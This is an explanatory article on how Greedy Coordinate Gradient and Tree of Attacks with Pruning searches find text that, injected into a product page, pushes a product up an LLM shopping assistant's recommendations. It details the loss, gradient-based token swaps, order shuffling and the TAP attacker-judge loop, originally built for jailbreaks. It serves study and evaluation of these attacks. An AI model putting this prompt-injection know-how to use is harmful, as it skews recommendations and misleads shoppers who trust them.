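# Greedy Coordinate Gradient and Tree of Attacks with Pruning as methods for manipulating what language models recommend

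## How a language model ranks products and how promotion is measured

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Search engines, online shops and chatbots now use these models to answer shoppers' questions. If someone asks for an affordable coffee machine, the service returns a short answer that names a few machines and gives a reason for each, instead of a page of links. The model draws much of that answer from product pages written by sellers, so a seller can try to change the answer by changing the page. Researchers have shown since 2024 that an automated search can find wording that moves a product up the list when added to its page.

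That research often uses two search methods. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) changes the added wording one small piece at a time, using calculations from inside the model to choose each change. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has a second language model write candidate wordings and keeps those that work best. Researchers first built both methods to defeat the safety training that makes models refuse harmful requests. Whether either method promotes a product depends on what counts as promotion, which depends on how the model produces its recommendation.

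### From a question to a ranked list

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, built a small version of the recommendation process using ten fictitious coffee machines. When a shopper types a query, a retrieval step fetches relevant product information from the web or a shop's catalogue, and the system combines everything into a single text, the prompt. The prompt starts with the operator's standing instructions to write a numbered list ranked according to the shopper's request. The product records come next, each with a name, description, price, capacity and customer rating, followed by the shopper's question. The recommender model (the language model that reads the retrieved product texts and writes the recommendation) was Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. A script then ranked the products by the order in which their names first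 appeared in the model's answer.

Researchers work out the ranking from the model's written answer because the model doesn't score the products. To make this easier, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, instructed the model to mention every product, give each its own paragraph and put the best first. Their program then matched paragraphs to products by similarity of spelling. They also used real web pages instead of invented records, cutting each page's extracted text to at most 1,000 characters.

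Live services vary more in whether they search the web and how many sources they use. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked three of them shopping questions from the Italian market with web search enabled. GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of cases, Perplexity's Sonar in all of them, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 44%. When a model doesn't search, it answers from what it learned in training, so a seller's recent additions to a page can't affect the answer. Answers used an average of 4.6 sources for GPT-5.5, 5.3 for Gemini and 9.0 for Sonar. Experiments that put eight or ten products in the prompt are therefore at the high end of current practice.

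A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The same prompt can therefore produce different rankings on different runs. The probability of a longer passage is found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose a product's name takes two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 at the start of the list and the second a probability of 0.8 once the first is there. The chance that the list opens with that name is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Raising a product's rank means raising probabilities like this one.

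A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and calculates token probabilities from these lists using its weights, which are numerical values set during training. A gradient measures how much an output of that calculation would change if each input number changed slightly. Someone with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can compute its token probabilities and gradients. The gradients help them find changes to the added text that are likely to raise the probability of the wanted answer. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. Anyone can have white-box access to Llama-2 because Meta published its weights, but outsiders have at most black-box access to the commercial models behind most shopping assistants.

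### What the seller controls

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the sellers' texts and the shopper's question as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in data the model will read in order to change the model's behaviour. In shopping, that data is a product page or description. The injected text is the words or tokens a seller adds to it, and the promoted product is the one whose position the added text is meant to improve.

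In this research, the seller can change the text of its own product, but not the operator's instructions, its rivals' pages, which pages are retrieved or their order in the prompt. Pfrommer and colleagues allow the seller only to add text in front of its existing page, and that text must come from a permitted set, such as texts below a certain length.

Both 2024 papers also assume that retrieval will return the seller's page. Kumar and Lakkaraju note that the seller otherwise has no influence at all. This assumption could fail because retrieval systems commonly convert each page into a list of numbers that represents its content (an embedding) and return the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Adding text that changes the embedding much could keep the page from being returned. Pfrommer and colleagues checked this with one embedding model, using a similarity measure on which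 identical texts score 1. Versions of a page with and without injected text had a median similarity of 0.93, and nearly all pairs scored 0.8 or more. The median for two arbitrary pages in their collection was 0.47. An edited page is therefore likely to be retrieved if the original ranked well above the cutoff. Retrieval is less certain if the original ranked just above it, since a small loss of similarity to the query could be enough to drop the page.

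They relax a different assumption in a later experiment, namely that the page's text reaches the prompt in the form in which the seller wrote it. A live search engine may split pages into pieces or summarise them first. (Pfrommer and colleagues call that assumption "white-box", which is a different use of the word from the one above and has nothing to do with the model's weights.)

### Scoring an answer

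Rank is the promoted product's position in the answer, where 1 is best. It is undefined for a product the answer leaves out, so Kumar and Lakkaraju rank such a product below every place on the list. Pfrommer and colleagues instead use a ranking score, where higher is better. With n products, the first one mentioned scores n, the second n − 1, and so on, and an unmentioned product scores 0. With eight products, for example, first place scores 8 and eighth place scores 1.

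A single answer is weak evidence of how well a promotion works, because the order of products in the prompt may vary and the model's output is partly random. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore define the seller's objective as an average. If S is the promoted product's ranking score when the injected text a is placed in front of its page, the seller seeks the a in the permitted set A that maximizes the expected value E[S], taken over the random order of products in the prompt and the randomness in the model's output.

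In this example with invented figures, kettle B is the promoted product and kettle A is its rival. Each is listed first in half of the prompts, and the answer always mentions both, so B scores 2 when the model names it first and 1 when it names it second. Without injected text, the model names B first in 60% of answers when B's page comes first in the prompt and in 20% when it comes second. B's expected scores are therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which average 1.4. Injected text raises the percentages to 90% and 70%, so the expected scores become 1.9 and 1.7, which average 1.8, a gain of 0.4 points. A tester who measured the original page in second position and the edited page in first would compare 1.2 with 1.9 and report a gain of 0.7, a good part of which came from moving the page up the prompt.

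How large is 0.4? That depends on the room there was to rise. The normalised gain divides the improvement by the greatest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (n − score before)

For the kettle, the measure is 0.4 / (2 − 1.4), or 67%. With n = 8, a product that rises from an average score of 2 to one of 7 has gained 5 of a possible 6 points, or 83%. The measure can compare products with different starting scores, but it turns small gains near the top into large percentages. With eight products, a rise from 6 to 7 is only one point but counts as 50%. The measure is therefore best read alongside the gain in points, and Pfrommer and colleagues report both.

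An average can also hide how often a product comes first, which is what a seller most cares about. A product that always comes second of eight has an average score of 7, and so does one that comes first in six answers out of seven and last in the other. The top-k success rate distinguishes them. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of trials in which the promoted product's rank is k or better. The formula is (1/N) Σ 1[rᵢ ≤ k], where N is the number of trials, rᵢ is the rank in trial i, and 1[rᵢ ≤ k] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At k = 1, the product that always comes second has a success rate of 0%, and the other has a success rate of 86%.

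A success rate means little without a baseline. If ten equally good products appear in shuffled order, each will be in the top five half of the time without any manipulation. Jin and colleagues chose a harder starting point. They took the last of about ten products that Amazon's search returned, kept it last in the prompt, and found that its success rate before any change was 0%. The four models they tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3) largely repeated the order of the products in the prompt. The success rates in this study therefore measure how often added text moves a product out of the worst position, and they cannot be converted to or from an expected score averaged over positions.

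### What moves rankings before anyone manipulates them

Before they injected anything, Pfrommer and colleagues tried to separate the influence of a product's page on its ranking from the influence of its reputation. If a model ranked products mainly by what their pages contain, honest editing would be an obvious way for sellers to promote them, but a page might hardly matter if the model relied on reputation.

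RAGDOLL, a dataset collected for this purpose, contains 1,147 product pages published by manufacturers. It covers 50 product categories, ten in each of five groups (personal care, electronics, appliances, home improvement, and garden and outdoors). The experiments use a controlled subset with exactly eight brands per category and one product per brand, so n is always 8. The recommender models in this part of the work were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, released in 2023 and the first half of 2024 and all since replaced by newer models.

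A well-known brand may also have a well-written page, so comparing real products would not separate the effect of the brand name from that of the page text. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page for each of the other seven products in its category, changing only the brand and model names. They then paired names with pages at random, put them in random order in the prompt and recorded the scores, repeating this 80 times per category. When GPT-4 Turbo ranked tablets, for example, the CHUWI page ranked poorly under almost any name, while the Samsung name ranked high on every page except CHUWI's.

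They summarised such patterns with the F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. When scores are grouped by product name, a value near 1 means the name makes no noticeable difference, while a large value means the scores depend heavily on it. For each category, they computed one F-statistic for the name, one for the page's content and one for the page's position in the prompt.

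The product's name strongly affected rankings by GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. Page content had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo, while for Llama 3 the name determined the ranking in some categories and the page content did in others. Position in the prompt affected every model's rankings, with products listed earlier tending to rank higher, even though the instructions said to put the best products first. For Mixtral, position had a much larger effect than name or page content, with a median F-statistic of about 127 across the 50 categories and an upper quartile of about 252. If each category supplied 640 scores (80 answers with eight products each), an F-statistic of 127 means that position alone accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in scores, and 252 means nearly three quarters.

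Later work on newer models supports the earlier finding about position but not the one about names. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When all ten had the same specifications, the models recommended the real brand in every one of 670 valid trials. Yet an invented brand won half of the time with a customer rating less than a tenth of a star higher. Over 14,395 trials, price, rating and number of reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in ranking, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. Brand's small share doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-4 Turbo result, because the shares depend on how widely the experimenters varied each factor. Chu and Hou also supplied clear numerical differences that a model could compare line by line, which manufacturers' prose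 seldom offers.

In a set-up closer to the earlier one, Monaco and colleagues placed five real product pages in the prompt and replaced the names on one of them with invented ones, keeping the facts the same. The page's rank fell, whereas rewriting the same facts in a more persuasive style barely improved it. Their models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Sonar and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the advantage of a familiar name is not limited to models from 2024. Familiarity is not the same as size, though. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) covers six models that answered from a category name alone, and they often left out large, established brands. How much a brand's prominence helped it varied by category.

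### Why the products must change places

A product's position in the prompt can affect its ranking more than injected text does, which can ruin a test of that text. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of position and of honest improvements to product text on 500 shopping queries with ten products each. Moving a product's unchanged text to the top of the prompt raised it by an average of 2.77 ranks in GPT-4o mini's answers and 1.61 in Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The best of ten methods for honestly improving the text gained 0.36 ranks on GPT-4o mini, and none of the ten helped on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Position also affects models that reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 ranked the same musical instrument noticeably better when it was first in the list than when it was tenth or twentieth.

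A tester cannot simply subtract the bonus a product gets from its position, because that bonus is neither known nor fixed. *Ranked by Position* (2026), which uses film recommendations, found that moving an unchanged item through the list shifted its average rank by up to 3.09 places. The best positions were somewhat after the start, and the very first and last ones were worse. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed three models a shop page with eight products in two rows of four and randomised the products' positions. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Strong position effects remained when the products came as a plain data list without page layout, and telling the model to ignore position did little to remove them. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash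 with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

A sound test puts the products in a random order, runs the model with and without the injected text, and repeats the comparison over many orders, so that position favours neither version. Kumar and Lakkaraju ran 200 such trials on text meant to promote a coffee machine that usually ranked second. They had searched for the text with the ten products in a fixed order, and in that order it very often put the machine first. When they shuffled the products, the same text lowered the machine's rank about as often as it raised it. The search had found wording that suited one arrangement of the prompt, which no seller can count on. The text helped only when they also shuffled the products during the search.

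## Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a token-by-token search using the model's gradients

Kumar and Lakkaraju found their text with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG starts from a filler text of fixed length and replaces one token at a time, choosing replacements that make a particular answer more probable. It needs white-box access. Zou, Wang and colleagues sought answers that agreed to harmful requests, while a seller would seek a list with the promoted product at the top.

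### A loss that measures how likely the wanted answer is

To improve a text step by step, a program needs a number that shows whether each change helped. This number is the loss, and lower is better. GCG's loss is

L = −log p(target string | prompt)

where the prompt includes the injected text, the target string is the opening that the attacker wants the model's answer to have, and log is the natural logarithm. Since the probability of a string is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

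L = −[log p(y₁ | prompt) + log p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + …]

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target string. The product name in the earlier example had two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. They contribute 0.693 and 0.223 to the loss, for a total of 0.916, which equals −log 0.4, the negative log of the two probabilities multiplied together. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the target string, and it grows without limit as the string's probability approaches zero.

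Some papers divide this sum by the number of tokens in the target string, including *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which describes a different search for text that promotes products. The division doesn't change which text has the lowest loss, because the target string stays the same throughout the search, but it does change the probability that a given loss corresponds to. A summed loss of 4.0 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. An average loss of 4.0 over five tokens corresponds to a sum of 20, or a probability of about two in a billion.

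The target string covers only the opening of the answer. Zou and colleagues chose this because many complete answers would serve the purpose, and the model might be unlikely to give the one they picked. They found that a model that began by agreeing to a request usually went on to fulfil it. Kumar and Lakkaraju used the number 1 followed by the promoted product's name. With a whole list as the target, the search would also have had to make the model rank the nine rivals in a particular order, which wouldn't help the seller.

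### Estimating every swap at once

An injected text of 20 tokens allows 640,000 single-token swaps if the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as Llama-2 does. Running the model on every swap would find the best one, but the search needs hundreds of swaps in a row, so this would take far too long. GCG instead uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every swap in a single calculation.

A gradient describes the effect of slight changes, but a token is a word fragment that can only be swapped for another. GCG therefore represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the token present is 1 and the rest are 0. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain that a model normally looks up a token's embedding in a table, which has no gradient, but that multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same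 embedding and does have one. The program can then compute how the loss would respond if each 0 or 1 changed slightly, as if a position could hold a mix of tokens.

Let xᵢ be the token now at position i of the injected text, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at that position. It has an entry gᵢ[v] for every token v in the vocabulary. Replacing xᵢ with v changes the entry for xᵢ from 1 to 0 and the entry for v from 0 to 1, so the estimate of the new loss is

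L(new) ≈ L + gᵢ[v] − gᵢ[xᵢ]

The last term is the same for every replacement at position i, so the tokens with the most negative gᵢ[v] are the most promising replacements at that position. The program gets all 640,000 estimates from one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which works back from the loss to the inputs.

Zou and colleagues took the one-hot gradient from two older methods, HotFlip and AutoPrompt. A 2020 method had already combined estimates with exact tests. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes how it shortlisted replacements by gradient and then measured the true change in loss for each.

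### One step of the search

After filling the injected text with placeholder tokens, the program repeats these steps:

1. Compute the loss and the gradient for the current text.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Make B copies of the text. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
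4. Run the model on every copy and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and return to step 1.

The search is "greedy" because it takes the best option at each step without looking ahead, and the "coordinate" is the single position that changes. Zou and colleagues used a text of 20 tokens with k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a later implementation, defaults to the same k and B but runs for 250 steps. With these settings, the gradient reduces the 640,000 possible swaps at each step to a shortlist of 5,120, and the program tests at most 512 of those.

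GCG succeeds far more often than AutoPrompt because it tests swaps at many positions in each step, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. If that position has no useful replacement, AutoPrompt gains nothing from the step, while GCG still has candidates at other positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step and tried to make models output exact strings, which averaged 16 tokens. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded for 57% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 3%. On Vicuna, another open model, the rates were 88% and 25%.

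In an invented example of one step, the summed loss is 4.0 and the gradient entry for the current token at some position is 0.3. Three tokens could replace it, with entries of −0.9, −0.6 and 0.0. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives predicted changes in loss of −1.2, −0.9 and −0.3. The shortlist holds two tokens, so the program tests the first two.

| Swap | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss | Probability of the target string |
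|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| B | −0.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.7% |
| C | −0.3 | 3.7 | not tested | unknown |

The search keeps swap B, which raises the target string's probability from 1.8% to 2.7%. A program that relied on the estimates alone would have chosen swap A and made the target string slightly less likely. Swap C might have been the best of the three, but the procedure never tested it because it wasn't shortlisted.

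Step 5 keeps the best copy even if its loss is higher than that of the text it replaces. The loss can therefore rise from one iteration to the next, and the last text of a run may not be the best. Gray Swan AI's program returns the text with the lowest loss from the whole run.

### Why the estimates need checking

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current text. The estimate assumes that this slope stays the same from the old token to the new one, but a swap is a large jump, and the loss can curve sharply in between. A swap that looks good in the estimate can therefore turn out badly, as swap A did.

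Cardoso and colleagues measured how rough the estimates are. They used GCG to find texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For 50 such features, they took texts from earlier runs, swapped in tokens from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest, and recorded which swaps improved the result. A token near the top of this shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top.

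They also sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary. More of the improvements then came from tokens with good gradient values, so the gradient helps discard most of the vocabulary. But it still ranked some useful tokens very low, mostly punctuation and formatting. Their objective differed from a seller's, so the exact proportions may not carry over to product lists, but the estimate relies on the same approximation in both cases.

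GCG uses exact tests to choose which swap to keep, so the gradient doesn't have to be accurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore trains a small predictor to estimate the gradient from the model's internal activity during the forward pass. This avoids the backward pass and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

The search can get stuck despite exact testing, because at some texts no single swap lowers the loss even though two swaps together would. The random choices in step 3 also lead different runs to different final texts. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly from the same starting text, the median gap between the best and worst final results was 20% of the strongest activation they had for that feature from ordinary text. Starting from model-written text gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of their comparisons. An effective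 text may therefore exist even when a run fails to find one, and a successful run may not have found the best one.

### From tokens back to characters

The program decodes the winning tokens into a string, which the seller puts on a page. When the recommender model's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) encodes the string again, it can produce different tokens, because several token sequences can spell the same string. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) gives the example of "aaaa". The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, always encodes this string as a single token, although the tokens "aaa" and "a", or "aa" twice, would also spell it.

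An optimised text can easily contain such a sequence. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical case in which a search settles on the tokens "abc" and "def", but the tokenizer always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". The model then receives tokens the search never tested, so the computed loss no longer applies.

The usual remedy is to decode and re-encode each candidate before testing it and discard any whose tokens change, which Gray Swan AI's program does by default. A search can instead re-encode each candidate and compute the loss on the resulting tokens. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* did this and found no noticeable effect on its success rate. Either remedy takes little compute compared with running the model, so re-encoding is mainly a problem when a search doesn't account for it.

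Such checks can still miss changes at the edges of the text, where its first or last characters may merge with neighboring characters on the page. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) examined 8,564 boundaries between model-written text and tool results, and found that encoding the two pieces together instead of separately changed the tokens at only 19. Merging at the edges is therefore rare in that kind of text, but a search would have to encode the injected text together with the surrounding product record to rule it out.

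The search must also exclude the reserved tokens that mark the structure of a conversation, such as the start of a user's turn. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a service that rebuilds each prompt from text and encodes the name of any reserved token in that text as ordinary characters. A reserved token that lowered the loss during the search could therefore lose its effect once the text is published.

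### The coffee-machine experiment

Kumar and Lakkaraju tried GCG against Llama-2 on two of their ten coffee machines, using a request for an affordable machine as the query. ColdBrew Master cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it. QuickBrew Express, the machine in the shuffling test described earlier, cost $89 and usually ranked second. For each machine, they put placeholder tokens in a field of its record and ran the search for 2,000 iterations. They didn't report k or B, so the number of texts they tested is unknown, but with the original setting of B = 512 it would be about a million per machine.

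ColdBrew Master went from unlisted to first within 100 iterations. Kumar and Lakkaraju then compared 200 answers generated with the finished text and 200 generated without it. The machine was missing from the answers without the text and came first in most of those with it. The loss has no term for readability, and the finished text was a jumble of word fragments and symbols.

In the published sample answer, the model listed ColdBrew Master first with its correct price and described it as relatively inexpensive. It put a $349 machine third, although the shopper had asked for something affordable and the catalogue included a $29 coffee press. The injected text did not change any prices in the prompt, so a shopper who checked the prices in the answer would have found no errors.

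QuickBrew Express took longer. Its rank fell during the early iterations, then rose to first within 1,000 iterations and stayed there for the rest of the run. It often came first when the text was included, after never doing so in the 200 answers without it. In both of these tests, the products appeared in the same order as during the search.

Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the products for each of 200 trials. The text for ColdBrew Master improved the product's rank in only about 40% of the trials and left it unchanged in nearly all the others. The text for QuickBrew Express brought no net benefit.

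The ColdBrew Master text rarely lowered its machine's rank, but this is weak evidence that it was more robust, because the machine had almost no room to fall. Without the text, it was almost always missing from the list, which already counts as the lowest rank. In most of the trials without a change, it probably remained unlisted. QuickBrew Express started near the top and could fall several places. The two texts may have depended on the order of the products to a similar degree, with the damage visible only for QuickBrew Express.

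The measure also counts how often the rank improved, not by how much. A move from unlisted to first counts the same as a move from fifth to fourth, so the 40% can't be converted into an average rank or the share of answers in which the machine came first.

Kumar and Lakkaraju's one-sentence description of GCG leaves out the exact tests. They write that each iteration picks a random token of the injected text and replaces it with one of the k tokens that have the highest gradient. Taken literally, this procedure would choose swap A in the example above as often as swap B. "Highest gradient" is also correct only for the gradient of the log-probability, because the best tokens have the most negative values when the gradient is of the loss.

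*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) gives almost the same short account. It uses GCG to find text that, when added to a scientific paper, makes a model begin its review with a chosen phrase, so that editors can recognise model-written reviews. Both papers present their method as GCG, so the missing step is probably missing only from their descriptions. But a reader who programmed the search from either description would get a much weaker method.

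### Searching over shuffled orders

To find a text that works wherever the product appears, the search can use an average loss. If π is an order of the products and a is the injected text, the new loss is the expected value over random orders:

L(a) = E_π[−log p(target string | prompt with a and order π)]

An example with invented figures shows how this changes the choice of swap. There are two possible orders, and the current text has a loss of 3.0 in each.

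| Swap | Loss in order 1 | Loss in order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| E | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

A search that uses only order 1 chooses swap D, which makes the average worse. A search that uses both orders chooses swap E.

Zou and colleagues had a similar problem, since they wanted one text that would work with many different requests. They added up the losses for several prompts and chose the swap with the lowest total. They summed the gradients too, after limiting the size of each so that no single prompt could dominate the shortlist. They added each new prompt only once the text worked on those already included, and found this more effective than using all of them from the start.

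Kumar and Lakkaraju used a method that needs less computation. At each iteration, they drew one random order and chose the best swap for that order alone. In the example, this search would still choose swap D whenever it drew order 1. But when it later drew order 2, it would start from a loss of 5.0 and look for a swap that lowers it. Over 2,000 iterations, the search draws many different orders, so wording that suits only one of them is unlikely to last.

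Shuffling during the search restored much of the lost effect. The text for ColdBrew Master now raised the product's rank in a much larger share of shuffled trials and almost never lowered it. The text for QuickBrew Express raised that product's rank far more often than it lowered it.

Kumar and Lakkaraju still ran the search with one question, one set of rivals and one model. A text's effect can depend on the wording of the shopper's question, just as it can on the order of the products. Varying the wording during the search might help, as varying the order did, but each additional source of variation makes it harder to find a text that works in every case. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reported weaker results when it used this method as a baseline on four other open models. The promoted product's average rank was between 3.5 and 5.8 among ten products in random order.

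### A likelier opening is only a proxy for a better rank

A seller wants a better expected rank, but GCG minimises the loss on a target string because a rank has no useful gradient. The rank comes from a finished answer, and a slight change in the token probabilities either leaves that answer unchanged or changes it abruptly. The probability of a fixed string changes smoothly and takes only one forward pass to compute. However, lowering the loss on that string can fail to improve the expected rank in several ways.

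One mismatch is that Kumar and Lakkaraju's target string starts with the number 1, while the successful answer they printed opens with a friendly sentence before the list. In an invented example, a model in 1% of cases starts its answer with the number, and otherwise greets the shopper first. Either way, it names the promoted product right after the number 10% of the time. The target string then has a probability of 0.1% and a loss of 6.9.

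One text might make the model skip the greeting 10% of the time instead of 1%, while the product's probability after the number stays at 10%. The target string's probability rises to 1% and the loss falls to 4.6, but the product is no more likely to top the list. Another text might not affect the greeting but raise the product's probability after the number from 10% to 50%, which lowers the loss only to 5.3. GCG would choose the first text, although the second makes the product five times as likely to come first.

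To avoid this kind of problem, Zou and colleagues used a longer target that repeated the request as well as agreeing to it. A text that changed the subject could easily produce a single agreeable word, but the model would then be agreeing to something else. The product's name serves the same purpose in a seller's target string, though the search can still spend effort on the tokens before the name.

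The loss also doesn't count any place below first. With ten products, a text that puts the promoted product first in 30% of answers and leaves it out of the rest earns an average ranking score of 3. A text that puts it first in 20% and second in the other 80% earns 9.2. A search that tries to make the target opening as likely as possible would tend to choose the first text, despite its lower score, because it makes first place more likely. That choice might suit a seller who cares only about first place, but not one who wants to appear near the top of most lists.

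When the search averages over shuffled orders, it averages the logarithms of the probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. If the target string has a probability of 0.5 in each of two orders, the average loss is 0.69. If it has a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other, the average loss is worse, at 0.86, even though the average probability is higher, at 0.55. The logarithm penalises very low probabilities heavily, so the search favours texts that avoid them in every order, even over texts with a higher average probability.

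For harmful requests, GCG can make the target opening likely without getting the model to comply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model continued with a harmless answer. The paper concludes that a lower loss on a fixed target doesn't reliably mean a stronger attack. This mismatch is probably less likely with product lists, because an answer that names a product as number 1 has already ranked it first. The model might still advise against buying the product, and neither the loss nor the rank would reflect that.

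Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed target with the expected reward, an average score over the answers the model might give. At each step, their program collects up to four answers and scores them. The loss falls when answers with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores become less likely. This change roughly doubled GCG's success rate on the safety-trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and raised it from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 with an added defence.

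The same formula would work with a ranking score as the reward. The search would then directly optimize the expected ranking score, which is the objective Pfrommer and colleagues set for the seller. Geisler and colleagues tested the formula only on harmful requests, so their gains don't show how much a seller would benefit. Each step would also be slower, because the program has to generate answers long enough to contain the ranking before it can score them.

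A simpler precaution is to search with GCG's loss but judge the texts by rank. The notes for Kumar and Lakkaraju's code, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, describe an option to test the text at regular intervals and plot the product's rank alongside the loss. Kumar and Lakkaraju also report their results as ranks, so the difference between loss and rank doesn't undermine their finding that the injected text promoted the two machines. However, a search that aimed at rank directly might have found better texts.

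## Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a search run by a second language model

GCG needs the recommender model's weights, so a seller usually can't run it on a commercial shopping assistant. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) works with only the assistant's answers. A second language model, the attacker model, writes candidate texts in ordinary sentences and revises the ones that work best. The search scores each text by the promoted product's position in the answer rather than by a loss.

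### The original search for jailbreaks

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) designed TAP to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained model to fulfil a harmful request. Besides the attacker, the search uses a target (the model under attack) and a judge, a third language model that assesses the prompts and the target's answers. In the main experiments, the attacker was Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4.

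The search starts from the harmful request and repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes b variations of each prompt still in play, after reading the earlier attempts and reasoning about what to change.
2. The judge reads the variations and removes any that have drifted off topic.
3. The program sends the rest to the target, and the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. A rating of 10 counts as success and ends the search.
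4. If no prompt succeeds, the program keeps the w prompts with the highest ratings and deletes the others.

The search stops after d rounds if no attack has succeeded. Mehrotra and colleagues set b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) classifies TAP as a beam search, which carries a fixed number of the best candidates from one level to the next.

A prompt is off topic if it no longer asks for what the original request asked for. For example, if the request was how to cut down a stop sign, a prompt about repairing one is off topic. Step 2 removes such prompts before they reach the target, which saves queries. Mehrotra and colleagues found that it also raised the success rate. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, the full method succeeded on 84% of 50 harmful requests and used an average of 22.5 queries. Without step 2, it succeeded on 72% and used an average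 of 55.4. The researchers suggest that off-topic prompts sometimes filled all ten places in step 4 and pushed out every on-topic prompt.

Branching made a larger difference. When the attacker model wrote only one variation per prompt, the success rate fell to 48%, even though the researchers ran this version 40 times on each request and counted a success if any run worked. PAIR, an older method in which the attacker model repeatedly revises a single prompt without branching or pruning, succeeded on 44% of the requests.

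### The ranking version, step by step

Pfrommer and colleagues adapted TAP to raise the promoted product's expected ranking score. Each node in their tree holds one injected text and a record of the earlier texts on the same branch, the recommender model's answers to them, the promoted product's scores and the attacker model's reflections on what to change. The record covers only the node's ancestors, so the attacker model can't use what it learned on one branch to revise texts on another.

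The attacker model writes the first texts, or roots, without any record to draw on. It has the promoted product's name and page but not the rivals' pages, although it later sees how the recommender model describes the rivals in its answers. The program then repeats three steps:

1. **Branching.** For each text still in play, the program asks the attacker model b times to reason about the record and write a new text.
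2. **Scoring.** The program adds each new text to the product's page, collects m answers with the products in random order and averages the promoted product's ranking scores. If the average exceeds n − δ, where n is the number of products and δ is a tolerance, the program returns that text and stops.
3. **Pruning.** The program sorts the new texts by average score, keeps the best w and deletes the rest.

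Pfrommer and colleagues used three roots, a branching factor of b = 3, a width of w = 5, a depth of d = 5 rounds and m = 2 answers per text, with n = 8 products and δ = 1. The first round therefore tests nine texts and each later round tests 15, for a maximum of 69. The search stops when a text averages more than 7 over its two answers, which requires scores of 8 and 8 or 8 and 7. The product must therefore come first in one answer and first or second in the other.

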